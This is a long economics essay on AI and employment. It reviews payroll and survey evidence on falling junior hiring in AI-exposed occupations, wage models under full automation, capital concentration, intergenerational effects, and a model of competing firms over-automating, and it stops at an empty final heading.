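If AI is displacing people, the first signs should appear in occupations where it can already do many of the tasks, which researchers call exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) looks for these signs in records from the American payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure.

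Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89 is 19 per cent less than 110). The same calculation gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

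The 19 per cent figure reflects firms hiring fewer young workers. It does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs, and the rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell. Pay hardly changed, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses or shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people in each occupation ask its model, Claude, to do tasks for them or to help with them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people had Claude do the task. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10 per cent, and the association weakened steadily with age. Employment was flat or rising where Claude mainly helped. This difference is hard to explain without AI. The task model predicts it, because a tool that raises a worker's output without taking over the task has no displacement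 effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and there are several reasons for caution.

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. After they adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, and is only weakly significant. The smaller figure is the better one if something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. If AI harms graduates precisely because it knows what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the real effect.
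- Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then fell back. Of the 30-point relative decline since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid the boom. The other 17 came after exposed occupations had returned to their earlier position.
- The gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, and that estimate is compatible with no gap at all. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration.

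*Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, a critique of the 2025 version of the study, suggests that the missing young people still do the work, but as contractors who no longer appear on payrolls. If that were the main explanation, the national survey should show a larger gap among employees than among all workers, because the figure for all workers would include these contractors. The gap is slightly smaller among employees, which counts against the idea, though the comparison stops in 2024.

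Government records show the same pattern as the payroll data. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The main cause was again a drop in hiring. But the drop was immediate, and very few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

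### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as an explanation that fits the early timing better. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Remote work gives firms a separate reason to avoid hiring beginners. Training a beginner takes up a senior colleague's time, and the firm benefits as the beginner becomes more skilled. If supervision takes more effort at a distance and trainees learn more slowly, hiring an experienced person looks more worthwhile.

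They tested this on 243 million new hires, taken from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation difference in an occupation's exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work persisted, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer beginners.

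Other evidence supports them on timing. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reports that the junior share of hires in the four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) shows that occupations consisting mostly of carrying out work, rather than judging it, were declining before the pandemic. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

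But remote work explains little of the gap in the payroll data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap fell only from 18 to 15 points. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams use different data, and one defines "junior" by age while the other uses the level of the role. Nobody has yet fully reconciled their results.

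Remote work probably explains much of the early fall in junior hiring, but it is harder to see why remote work would keep widening the gap in 2026. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out large effects of AI. AI has likely contributed to the gap, because the gap is still growing and is widest where AI does the task outright. That contribution could be anywhere from small to most of the 19 per cent.

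### Graduates, adopting firms and managers' plans

Fewer junior jobs should mean more unemployed graduates, unless they find other work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined whether AI had raised unemployment among recent American graduates, using the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. It found no jump in unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

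This is good evidence against a sudden crisis but weaker evidence against gradual harm, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed. Young people without degrees are also an imperfect comparison group. Some of them do clerical work that AI can do, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment fell in exposed occupations that few graduates enter. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* has the same problem, because it concludes that AI is probably not to blame on the grounds that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees.

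Firms that spend heavily on AI do not seem to be cutting entry-level staff. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs, in which the biggest spenders' entry-level headcount grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted AI. But AI may not have caused that growth, since thriving firms can afford both software and staff. A firm that uses AI to win customers may also hire while its competitors cut jobs, and those cuts would not appear in a study of adopters.

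Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, and more so for beginners. The survey did not support Rost and Stephany's prediction that AI would increase demand for experienced staff. At firms with falling sales, 42 per cent expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 per cent at firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Firms may be most drawn to AI when money is short, or managers may be attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

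In an experiment within the survey, Rost and Stephany randomly assigned managers to imagine needing more capacity for either standardised work or work that required judgement. Managers in the judgement group were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. A beginner's prospects therefore depend heavily on which tasks the firm would give them, as the task model implies, although the managers' choice was hypothetical.

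### Layoffs and the labour share

Layoff announcements are a poor measure of displacement, though they attract more attention than any of this evidence. The recruitment and outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in the United States in 2025 for which employers cited AI, out of roughly 1.2 million announced cuts. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, mostly without an announcement, so the cuts blamed on AI were well under 1 per cent of all layoffs and dismissals that year. Employers can exaggerate AI's part in a layoff, as the previous section explained, but the count also misses the junior posts that firms never advertised, which is where the payroll data show the change.

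The labour share is in principle a better indicator, because in the task model automation lowers it even when wages rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent of output in the American nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. But most of the decline came before firms used language models, and economists also attribute it to imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people. The figure is consistent with automation outpacing the creation of new tasks for decades, but it is not enough to determine how much AI has contributed.

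Job losses among young workers would probably be too small to see in aggregate figures. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19 per cent gap and none of those affected found other work, total employment would fall by roughly 1 per cent, and total wages by less because the young earn less. An ordinary change in interest rates or government spending could hide an effect of that size.

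As of late 2026, displacement by AI is not visible in total American employment or unemployment, though it probably is in the hiring of young people for exposed jobs. On this evidence, the firms that ADP tracks have not eliminated enough wage income to endanger their own sales. The fear that they will depends on displacement spreading to older and better-paid workers.

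## Who earns what if machines can do nearly all work

Suppose that displacement spreads to older and better-paid workers, and continues until machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well as people. This is full automation, and the AI that would make it possible is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Wages would not necessarily fall to zero. Economists who have modelled this case get results ranging from a fall of more than half to a rise, depending mainly on how scarce the machines are and what else people need in order to produce and to live.

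### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo, one of the two economists behind the task model, starts from the assumption that computers could do any work if they had enough computing power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that growth cannot do without. If the amount of it stayed fixed while the economy grew, its price would rise without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work is work whose amount can stay fixed without holding back growth, and here he suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.)

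Firms eventually automate all essential, or "bottleneck", work. The number of people is roughly fixed, so if only people did an essential task, its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until it exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do the task. People may keep doing this work alongside machines, but no employer will pay them more than the machines cost. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because people do it for less than a computer would cost.

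When machines can do all bottleneck work, and there is no supplementary work, total output is

output = value of a unit of computing × (computing power + human labour),

with human labour measured by the computing power needed to replace it. Suppose that an economy has 100 workers, that replacing each one takes one unit of computing, and that each unit adds £40,000 a year to output.

| Units of computing | Output | Total wages | Wage per worker | Labour share |
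|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £8 million | £4 million | £40,000 | 50% |
| 900 | £40 million | £4 million | £40,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | £400 million | £4 million | £40,000 | 1% |

The labour share approaches zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't. The wage stays at £40,000 because each worker still frees one unit of computing for other uses. If AI also does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise too, because better technology makes each unit of labour and computing more productive. If technology doubled productivity in the example, the wage would be £80,000. The labour share would still approach zero, because growth in computing power would raise output further.

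Today's economy is far from the situation in the bottom row. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can together perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of those computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would match the brains' capacity in about 16 to 23 years. The brain is only a rough guide, because a machine may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

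Whether workers experience the change as gradual or sudden depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms may already have the computing power to do so as soon as someone finds a method. Restrepo shows that, in this case, pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with that skill could do.

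### Automation against the growth of capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to full automation in more detail. They rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines steadily become able to do more complex tasks. Each advance displaces workers, but it also leads owners to build more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

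People earn more than machines as long as they are scarcer. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and a worker and a machine produce the same amount at any task both can do. If machines can do half the tasks, there are few people for the other half, so they earn more than machines. When machines can do more than ten-elevenths of the tasks, there are more people than the remaining tasks need. Some of them have to do tasks that machines can also do, and then nobody earns more than a machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations with this ratio of capital to labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and then fall by about 85 per cent, so rising wages are poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

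They simulate four possibilities:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
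| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of hard ones left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the starting values used, a collapse leaves the wage at a little over a third of its initial level. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover because owners keep building machines until people are scarce again in the tasks that remain.

In the long run, wages depend on how fast capital can grow compared with how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year. If the share of human-only tasks shrinks faster than that, wages end up at the level of a machine's earnings. If it shrinks by between 9 and 18 per cent a year, wages still grow, but faster automation slows that growth. Below 9 per cent, faster automation makes wages grow faster. The percentages come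 from an illustrative model and are no guide to real economies, but the reasoning explains why heavy investment in machines protects wages as long as some tasks still require people.

Nobody knows how long the tail of hard tasks is. Korinek and Suh argue that it must end somewhere because the human brain has finite computing capacity, which limits the complexity of what it can do. AI has already taken over some software review, which might have seemed part of the tail.

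Restrepo is more optimistic about total wages, arguing that they cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. In his thought experiment, a representative one per cent of workers move to a zone without AI and produce exactly as they did before AGI. If the economy already arranges production efficiently, the move cannot raise total output, so these workers must have been adding at least as much where they were. In a competitive market, employers pay workers what they add.

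The argument holds only if people and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in a real AI-free zone would also need land, energy, buildings and ordinary machinery, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. Wages can fall in Korinek and Suh's simulations because workers start with plenty of machinery, and its owners can earn more from it elsewhere once it can do more tasks. After the collapse, the wage equals what workers in the model would earn with no machinery. Restrepo accepts that other scarce resources weaken his guarantee, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He argues that the combined income from wages and those other resources would still rise, but this would do little for a tenant who owns none of those resources. The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, so some could lose heavily even if it holds.

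### What comparative advantage guarantees

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why people might still have paid work when machines are better at everything: general equilibrium limits, preference limits and moral limits. General equilibrium limits rest on comparative advantage, which guaranteed the horse in the first section a task but not enough earnings to cover its upkeep. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, describes a popular version of this argument, in which AI surpasses people as much as people surpass ants. According to the argument, trade with people could still be worthwhile because the AI's time always has some other use.

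Suppose that in an hour a rented server can review 50 contracts or give 10 maths lessons, while a person can review one contract or give one lesson. The person should teach, because an hour of her teaching frees six minutes of server time, enough to review five contracts, whereas she could review only one in that hour. If the server rents for £200 an hour, a lesson from it costs £20, so she can charge up to £20 for hers.

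Comparative advantage supports wages only as long as computing power is scarce. If computing power becomes so plentiful that the rent falls to £20 an hour, she can charge only £2. If the server has enough time for all the lessons and all the contracts, her hour is worth nothing.

If her pay falls from £20 to £2 an hour, she need not be poorer, because machine-made goods become cheaper too. The price of a contract review drops from £4 to 40p, so an hour's pay still buys five. But she also needs food and somewhere to live, and her eight lessons a day now bring in £16 instead of £160. If a day's food and rent still cost £60 because farmland, building land and energy are scarce, she can no longer live on her wage. Restrepo's steady wages and a wage below subsistence are therefore both possible, and whether she can live on her pay depends on the prices of things machines cannot make more plentiful.

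Scarce resources can also slow the growth of capital. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of total income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years people earn no more than machines, even though some tasks still require people.

Comparative advantage also doesn't reserve any essential work for people. Restrepo points out that a large country trading with a small one often produces both goods and sets their prices. AI would be in the large country's position. When demand for lessons exceeds what people can teach, for example, AI teaches the rest, and the cost of an AI lesson limits what a human teacher can charge.

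### Preferences and moral rules

Susskind's preference limits come from customers who want a person to do the work. They may admire the skill behind a hand-made suit, or want comfort from someone who can feel what they feel. His clearest case is chess, which has become more popular because people like to watch people play, even though a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and no human can now compete with the best programs.

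Enough demand of this kind would push wages above Restrepo's limit. In the bottom row of his example, suppose people insist on spending a fifth of all income on human services and will accept no machine version at any price. The 100 workers would then share £80 million, or £800,000 each. Wages therefore depend on whether people go on spending a large share of their income on human work as machine alternatives get better and cheaper. Restrepo doubts they will, at least where results matter. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Susskind himself notes that tastes change and that people may come to prefer the machine's work.

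Chess is also a weak model for employment, because a match between two players can entertain millions of viewers. Care and teaching are more promising, since each worker can attend to only a few people at a time. But a preference for human workers supports a living wage only if customers will pay much more for a person than for a machine.

Moral limits apply where people think a human being ought to decide, however good the machine is. For example, someone might hold that only a person can take responsibility for a prison sentence. Susskind thinks such a limit can last only if the reason for it has nothing to do with results. If the reason is that human judges make fewer mistakes or explain themselves better, a good enough machine removes the limit. Moral limits have an advantage over preferences because a law can enforce them on every firm at once, so a firm that keeps people in the role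 doesn't lose business to one that replaces them.

Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans, even though machines could do them, "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, human labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. They also simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. In their baseline AGI scenario, the government starts slowing automation after about 14 years, and wages then grow steadily instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it produces only a tiny fraction of what it could.

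Keeping a person in charge may not preserve much work, either. A court could employ one judge to sign thousands of machine-written decisions, much as the software reviewers in the second section came to approve changes without comment. A strong preference for human service seems the most likely of the three limits to support many people, and it is the hardest to predict.

### Who would own the machines

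In the main versions of Korinek and Suh's model, one household represents everyone. It supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even when wages collapse. Real households own very different amounts of capital.

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Tools need workers, so when the rich added more tools, each tool earned less and wages rose. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour support this view. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality. An extra robot would stay useful however many there were, and capital's share of income could rise towards 100 per cent.

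Ownership of capital in the United States is already far more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among households, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent and the poorer half own 1 per cent. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house would gain little value from automation, because it isn't used to build or run AI systems.

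Small differences in saving rates and returns lead to large differences in wealth over time. Suppose one family has £10 million, earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests four-fifths of that return, while another has £100,000, earns 7 per cent and reinvests half. After fifty years, the richer family's wealth has grown from 100 times the other's to about 840 times. Trammell and Patel expect the gap in returns to persist because many fast-growing AI companies are private and small investors cannot buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000.

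They also expect inequality between countries to widen. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and they would lose this advantage if production no longer needed workers. They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because owners could otherwise build their robots wherever taxes were lowest. They acknowledge that the tax would slow growth.

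Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both that labour's share will go to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. He argues that the essay mixes several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters because owners have to replace worn-out machines before they can spend any profit. If £90 of every £100 of output goes to the machines' owners but they spend £50 on replacements, they keep £40, and the workers' £10 is a fifth of the remaining £50. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year. Such losses make capital's gain smaller than its share of output suggests, but they do not stop that share from rising.

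The forecast also depends on what owners do. Their heirs may squander the money or give it away, as many have in the past, and Trammell and Patel reach the most extreme outcomes only by assuming that some families keep saving for generations. A reader commenting below their essay raises a more radical objection, that AI systems may end up owning the capital themselves because they would have far more information than human investors about which new assets were worth having.

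A progressive tax would be easier to pass before ownership becomes very concentrated, because wealth brings political influence. Concentrated income could also hurt firms if rich owners spend less of it than workers would have.

### Why better machines could leave later generations poorer

Low wages now can also mean less capital later, because many people save from their pay. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, study machines that replace young, unskilled workers but make older, skilled workers more productive. The young earn less, so they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation starts work in an economy with less capital and less skill, which lowers its wages further. Each generation may be worse off than the one before until the decline eventually levels off.

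A simplified version with one kind of worker shows how this can happen. People work when young and live on their savings when old. Each generation earns wages of 200, spends 100 and puts 100 into tools, which the next generation of workers uses. Tools and labour together produce 40 times the square root of the amount of tools, or 400. Half goes to the workers and half to the old, who own the tools, so each old generation has 200 to live on.

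Then somebody invents a robot that needs no workers and pays back 2.5 times its cost over a generation. Tools pay back only twice their cost, so savers switch to robots. As tools become scarcer, they earn more. Savers stop switching when they hold 64 in tools, because tools then also pay back 2.5 times their cost.

| | Wage | Spending when young | Spending when old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 200 | 100 | 200 |
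| First generation to buy robots | 200 | 100 | 250 |
| Every later generation | 160 | 80 | 200 |

The first buyers gain because they earned the old wage and get the new return. Their children have fewer tools to work with, so they earn 160 and save only 80. The higher return just makes up for the smaller savings. Total output rises from 400 to 410 for one generation and then falls to 360, even though every investor made the most profitable choice. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, by Jeffrey Sachs, Seth Benzell and Guillermo Lagarda, has the same pattern of a temporary rise in output that can end in lower wages and consumption.

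Of the work covered in this section, *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to describing automation that harms its own beneficiaries. It asks whether smart machines could leave people unable to buy what the machines produce, and finds that under certain conditions everyone is worse off in the long run. The outcome depends heavily on those conditions. *Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, finds that harm to the young and to later generations is more likely when the saving rate is low. In some versions of its model, small improvements in robots make people poorer while large ones make them better off.

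The government can prevent the loss in the example by taking 40 from each old generation and giving it to the young. If the young keep saving half of what they receive, every generation spends 100 when young and 210 when old, more than before the robots. Sachs and Kotlikoff found that the right transfers between generations can make them all better off. Benzell and colleagues also favour carefully designed redistribution over blunt measures such as restricting the supply of labour.

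The weakest assumption in the example is that all saving comes from wages. Rich people save much of their income from capital, and many leave it to their children. If owners reinvest enough of their profits, the total stock of tools and robots need not shrink, and later generations as a whole need not become poorer. A young person with no inheritance would still depend on a low wage and find it hard to start saving. Trammell and Patel therefore expect inheritance to matter much more than it does now, and suggest taxing large bequests to subsidise small ones.

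## How competing firms could automate away their own customers

Firms could hurt one another by automating, as the two supermarkets in the first section did, long before machines can do all work. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyse the same problem for any number of firms, let each firm choose how much to automate, and compare government policies. Their main result is that competing firms automate more than is good for their own profits, even if every firm understands what is happening.

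### How the model works

The model covers one industry over one period. It has *N* identical firms, each with the same number of tasks, and either an employee or an AI system can do each task with the same output. An employee costs the wage *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*.

Employees spend a share λ of their pay on the industry's products. An employee who loses a task recovers a share η of the lost pay, the income replacement rate, through another job or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

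ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

The industry's other sales go to outside buyers, whose spending doesn't depend on the wages the industry pays. All firms sell at the same market price and split sales equally, so a firm that automates a task bears only ℓ/*N* of the demand loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

The last parameter is integration friction, *k*. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs an extra *k*α.

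A firm goes on automating until the saving on the next task only just covers the integration cost and the firm's own share of the lost sales. That happens when *s* = *k*α + ℓ/*N*, so each firm automates the share

α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole demand loss and choose

α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. (Firms automate nothing if a result is below zero, and everything if it is above one.) A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss. The joint optimum gives no weight to workers, so the gap measures over-automation only from the owners' point of view.

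### A worked example

In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, seven firms compete, and a task costs £1 in wages or 30p with AI, so automating it saves 70p (*c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, *k* = 1, *N* = 7). The displaced worker loses 70p after finding other income and would have spent half of that in the industry, so demand falls by 35p. The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automates the task bears 5p of it. Each firm therefore automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although together they would earn the most at 35 per cent.

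When all firms automate the same share, α, profit per task-position changes by (*s* − ℓ)α − *k*α²/2 compared with no automation, where the second term is the sum of the integration costs. The gain is 6.1p (0.061 of the wage) at 35 per cent automation, but only 1.6p (0.016) at 65 per cent.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task-position | Workers' income per task-position |
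|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1p | 75.5p |
| 2 | 52.5% | +4.6p | 63p |
| 7 | 65% | +1.6p | 54.5p |
| 50 | 69% | +0.2p | 51.5p |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51p |

Competition among seven firms wastes almost three-quarters of what they could have gained, but they still earn slightly more than before they automated. Workers lose much more, since their income falls from £1 to 54.5p.

The last row is zero only because the chosen numbers make the demand loss exactly half the saving. With very many firms, the change in profit is *s*(*s*/2 − ℓ)/*k*. If displaced workers recovered 20 per cent of their pay instead of 30, the demand loss would be 40p, and even seven firms would end up 1.4p worse off per task-position than if none had automated.

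Even if the firms in the example automated every task, demand would not fall to zero, because displaced workers would still spend 15p per task-position in the industry and outside buyers would spend as much as before. Sales would reach zero only if there were no outside buyers and displaced workers recovered none of their lost income.

### When every firm ends up worse off than before

Without integration costs, each firm automates either everything or nothing. It automates everything if the saving per task exceeds its own share of the demand loss (*s* > ℓ/*N*). Suppose a task costs £1 with a worker and 60p with AI, so automating it saves 40p. Suppose also that workers spend 80 per cent of their pay in the industry and recover a quarter of their lost income, so the demand loss is 60p. With seven firms, each bears less than 9p of the loss from automating one of its own tasks, so all of them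 automate everything. Each then loses 60p of sales per task to save 40p, which leaves it 20p per task worse off than if none had automated.

This is the supermarkets' prisoner's dilemma with more players. It arises only if the saving from automation is smaller than the demand loss, so AI must cost more than a share 1 − λ(1 − η) of the wage. With λ and η back at 0.5 and 0.3, that threshold is 65 per cent. The worst case for firms is therefore "so-so" automation, which is barely cheaper than the worker. If AI cost 10 or 20 per cent of the wage, the firms together would gain from full automation, and without integration costs there would be no gap between how much they automate and how much is best for them jointly.

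When there are integration costs, cheap AI also closes the gap between the firms' own choice and their joint optimum, provided that *s* − ℓ is at least *k*, because both are then 100 per cent. Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026) describes a version of the paper dated 3 June, which adds a discussion of an economy without wages to the March version. According to the review, even a planner who cares about workers would eventually favour full automation in that economy, and a tax on automation would lose its purpose and be replaced by a basic income paid out of profits.

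### Why foresight and agreements fail

A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, because their automation lowers its sales by the same amount whatever it decides. Even if it expects every firm to automate 65 per cent and profits to fall, it still earns more by automating 65 per cent itself.

Suppose the seven firms agree to stop automating at 35 per cent. A firm that secretly goes to 65 per cent gains 4.5p per task-position, while its six rivals together lose 9p. All seven have the same incentive to break the agreement, but if they all do, each loses 4.5p.

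An agreement among only some of the firms solves only part of the problem. If *M* of the *N* firms act together, each member automates (*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If four of the seven agree, each of the four automates 50 per cent, while the other three still automate 65 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give several reasons why an agreement covering every firm is unlikely. Rivals cannot easily check how much of a firm's work AI does, each firm's effect on any one rival is too small to be worth a negotiation, and punishment cannot easily make a firm that has automated employ people again. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing not to cut costs.

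Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation that would fail in a single encounter, because if one firm cheats today, its rivals may stop holding back tomorrow. The paper's reasons for doubting this are plausible, particularly in industries with many firms, but its model covers only one period, so it can't be used to test them.

### Entry, falling wages and better AI

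When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add an entry cost to the model, lower profits keep some firms out of the market, but each remaining firm still bears only part of the demand loss and so can still automate too much. In a numerical search over cases where the demand loss exceeded the saving, more than 94 per cent had enough firms for over-automation to occur.

In a few cases the threat of automation limits the number of firms. Suppose each firm has one task, which AI can do for 40p less than a worker, with no integration costs. Workers spend all their pay in the industry, and each automated task reduces demand by 90p, split equally among the firms. Outside buyers spend £6. With two firms, each would lose 45p by automating its own task to save 40p, so neither automates and each earns £3. With three, each would lose only 30p by automating its own task, so all would automate and earn £1.50 each.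 If entry costs £1.80, the third firm stays out, although it would have entered for the £2 it could earn without automation. The two firms keep their human staff because competition is weak.

Falling wages narrow the gap but don't close it. As displaced workers look for jobs, wages drop and automating the next task saves less. In the paper's example, the wage falls by 5p for every ten percentage points of automation. Firms then automate 44 per cent of tasks and the wage falls to 78p. The joint optimum is 26 per cent, which leaves a gap of 18 percentage points.

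That benchmark treats the wage as fixed, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Owners as a group profit from lower wages, because each pound cut from the wage bill costs them only the 50p that workers would have spent with them. If the firms took this into account when choosing together, they would automate about 36 per cent, and the gap would be 8 points. Competing firms would still automate too much for their own good, but part of the pay that workers lose would go to the owners.

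The effect of better AI depends on whether it becomes cheaper or more productive. A lower price raises the share of tasks firms choose to automate and the share that would be best for them collectively by the same amount, so the gap between the two stays the same until firms choose to automate every task. If AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm can also use it to take sales from rivals. When the rivals do the same, the gains cancel out and every firm has automated more.

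Suppose AI produces 20 per cent more per task than a worker does in the seven-firm example, with outside spending of £10 and one task-position per firm. Automation rises from 65 to about 89 per cent, while the level that is best for the firms jointly stays at 35 per cent. But output is 18 per cent higher than with no automation, and the price is 29 per cent lower. The model measures income in money, so it leaves out what buyers gain from the extra output and lower price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this omission and do not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off overall.

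### What happens when owners spend their profits

In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the industry. In an extension, they spend a share *h* of their profits there, which makes each firm behave as if it had fewer rivals. In place of *N*, the formula for its choice has

*N̂* = *N*(1 − *h*) + *h*.

If owners of the seven firms spend half their profits in the industry, *N̂* is 4 and each firm automates 61 per cent of its tasks. If they spend 90 per cent, *N̂* is 1.6 and each firm automates 48 per cent. The joint optimum remains 35 per cent, which the firms reach only if owners spend all their profits in the industry.

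This appears to contradict the paper's Proposition 10, in which the externality vanishes once *h* reaches ℓ/*s*. That threshold is one half in the example, where the formula still gives a gap of 26 points. The results differ because Proposition 10 assumes no integration costs. Each automated task then gives owners the full 70p, and the 35p they spend replaces exactly what workers stopped spending.

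Because of integration costs, firms save very little on the last tasks they automate. At 61 per cent, integration costs take up about 61p of the 70p. Owners keep less than 9p and spend about 4p of it, while workers spend 35p less. Total sales fall, and rivals bear most of the loss.

At the threshold in Proposition 10, owners spend enough that automation stops reducing the industry's total sales. They can reach it without spending more than their whole profit only if ℓ is no larger than *s*. In that case, without integration costs, full automation costs the firms nothing as a group, so there is no gap for owners' spending to remove.

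### Retraining, basic income, profit taxes and worker ownership

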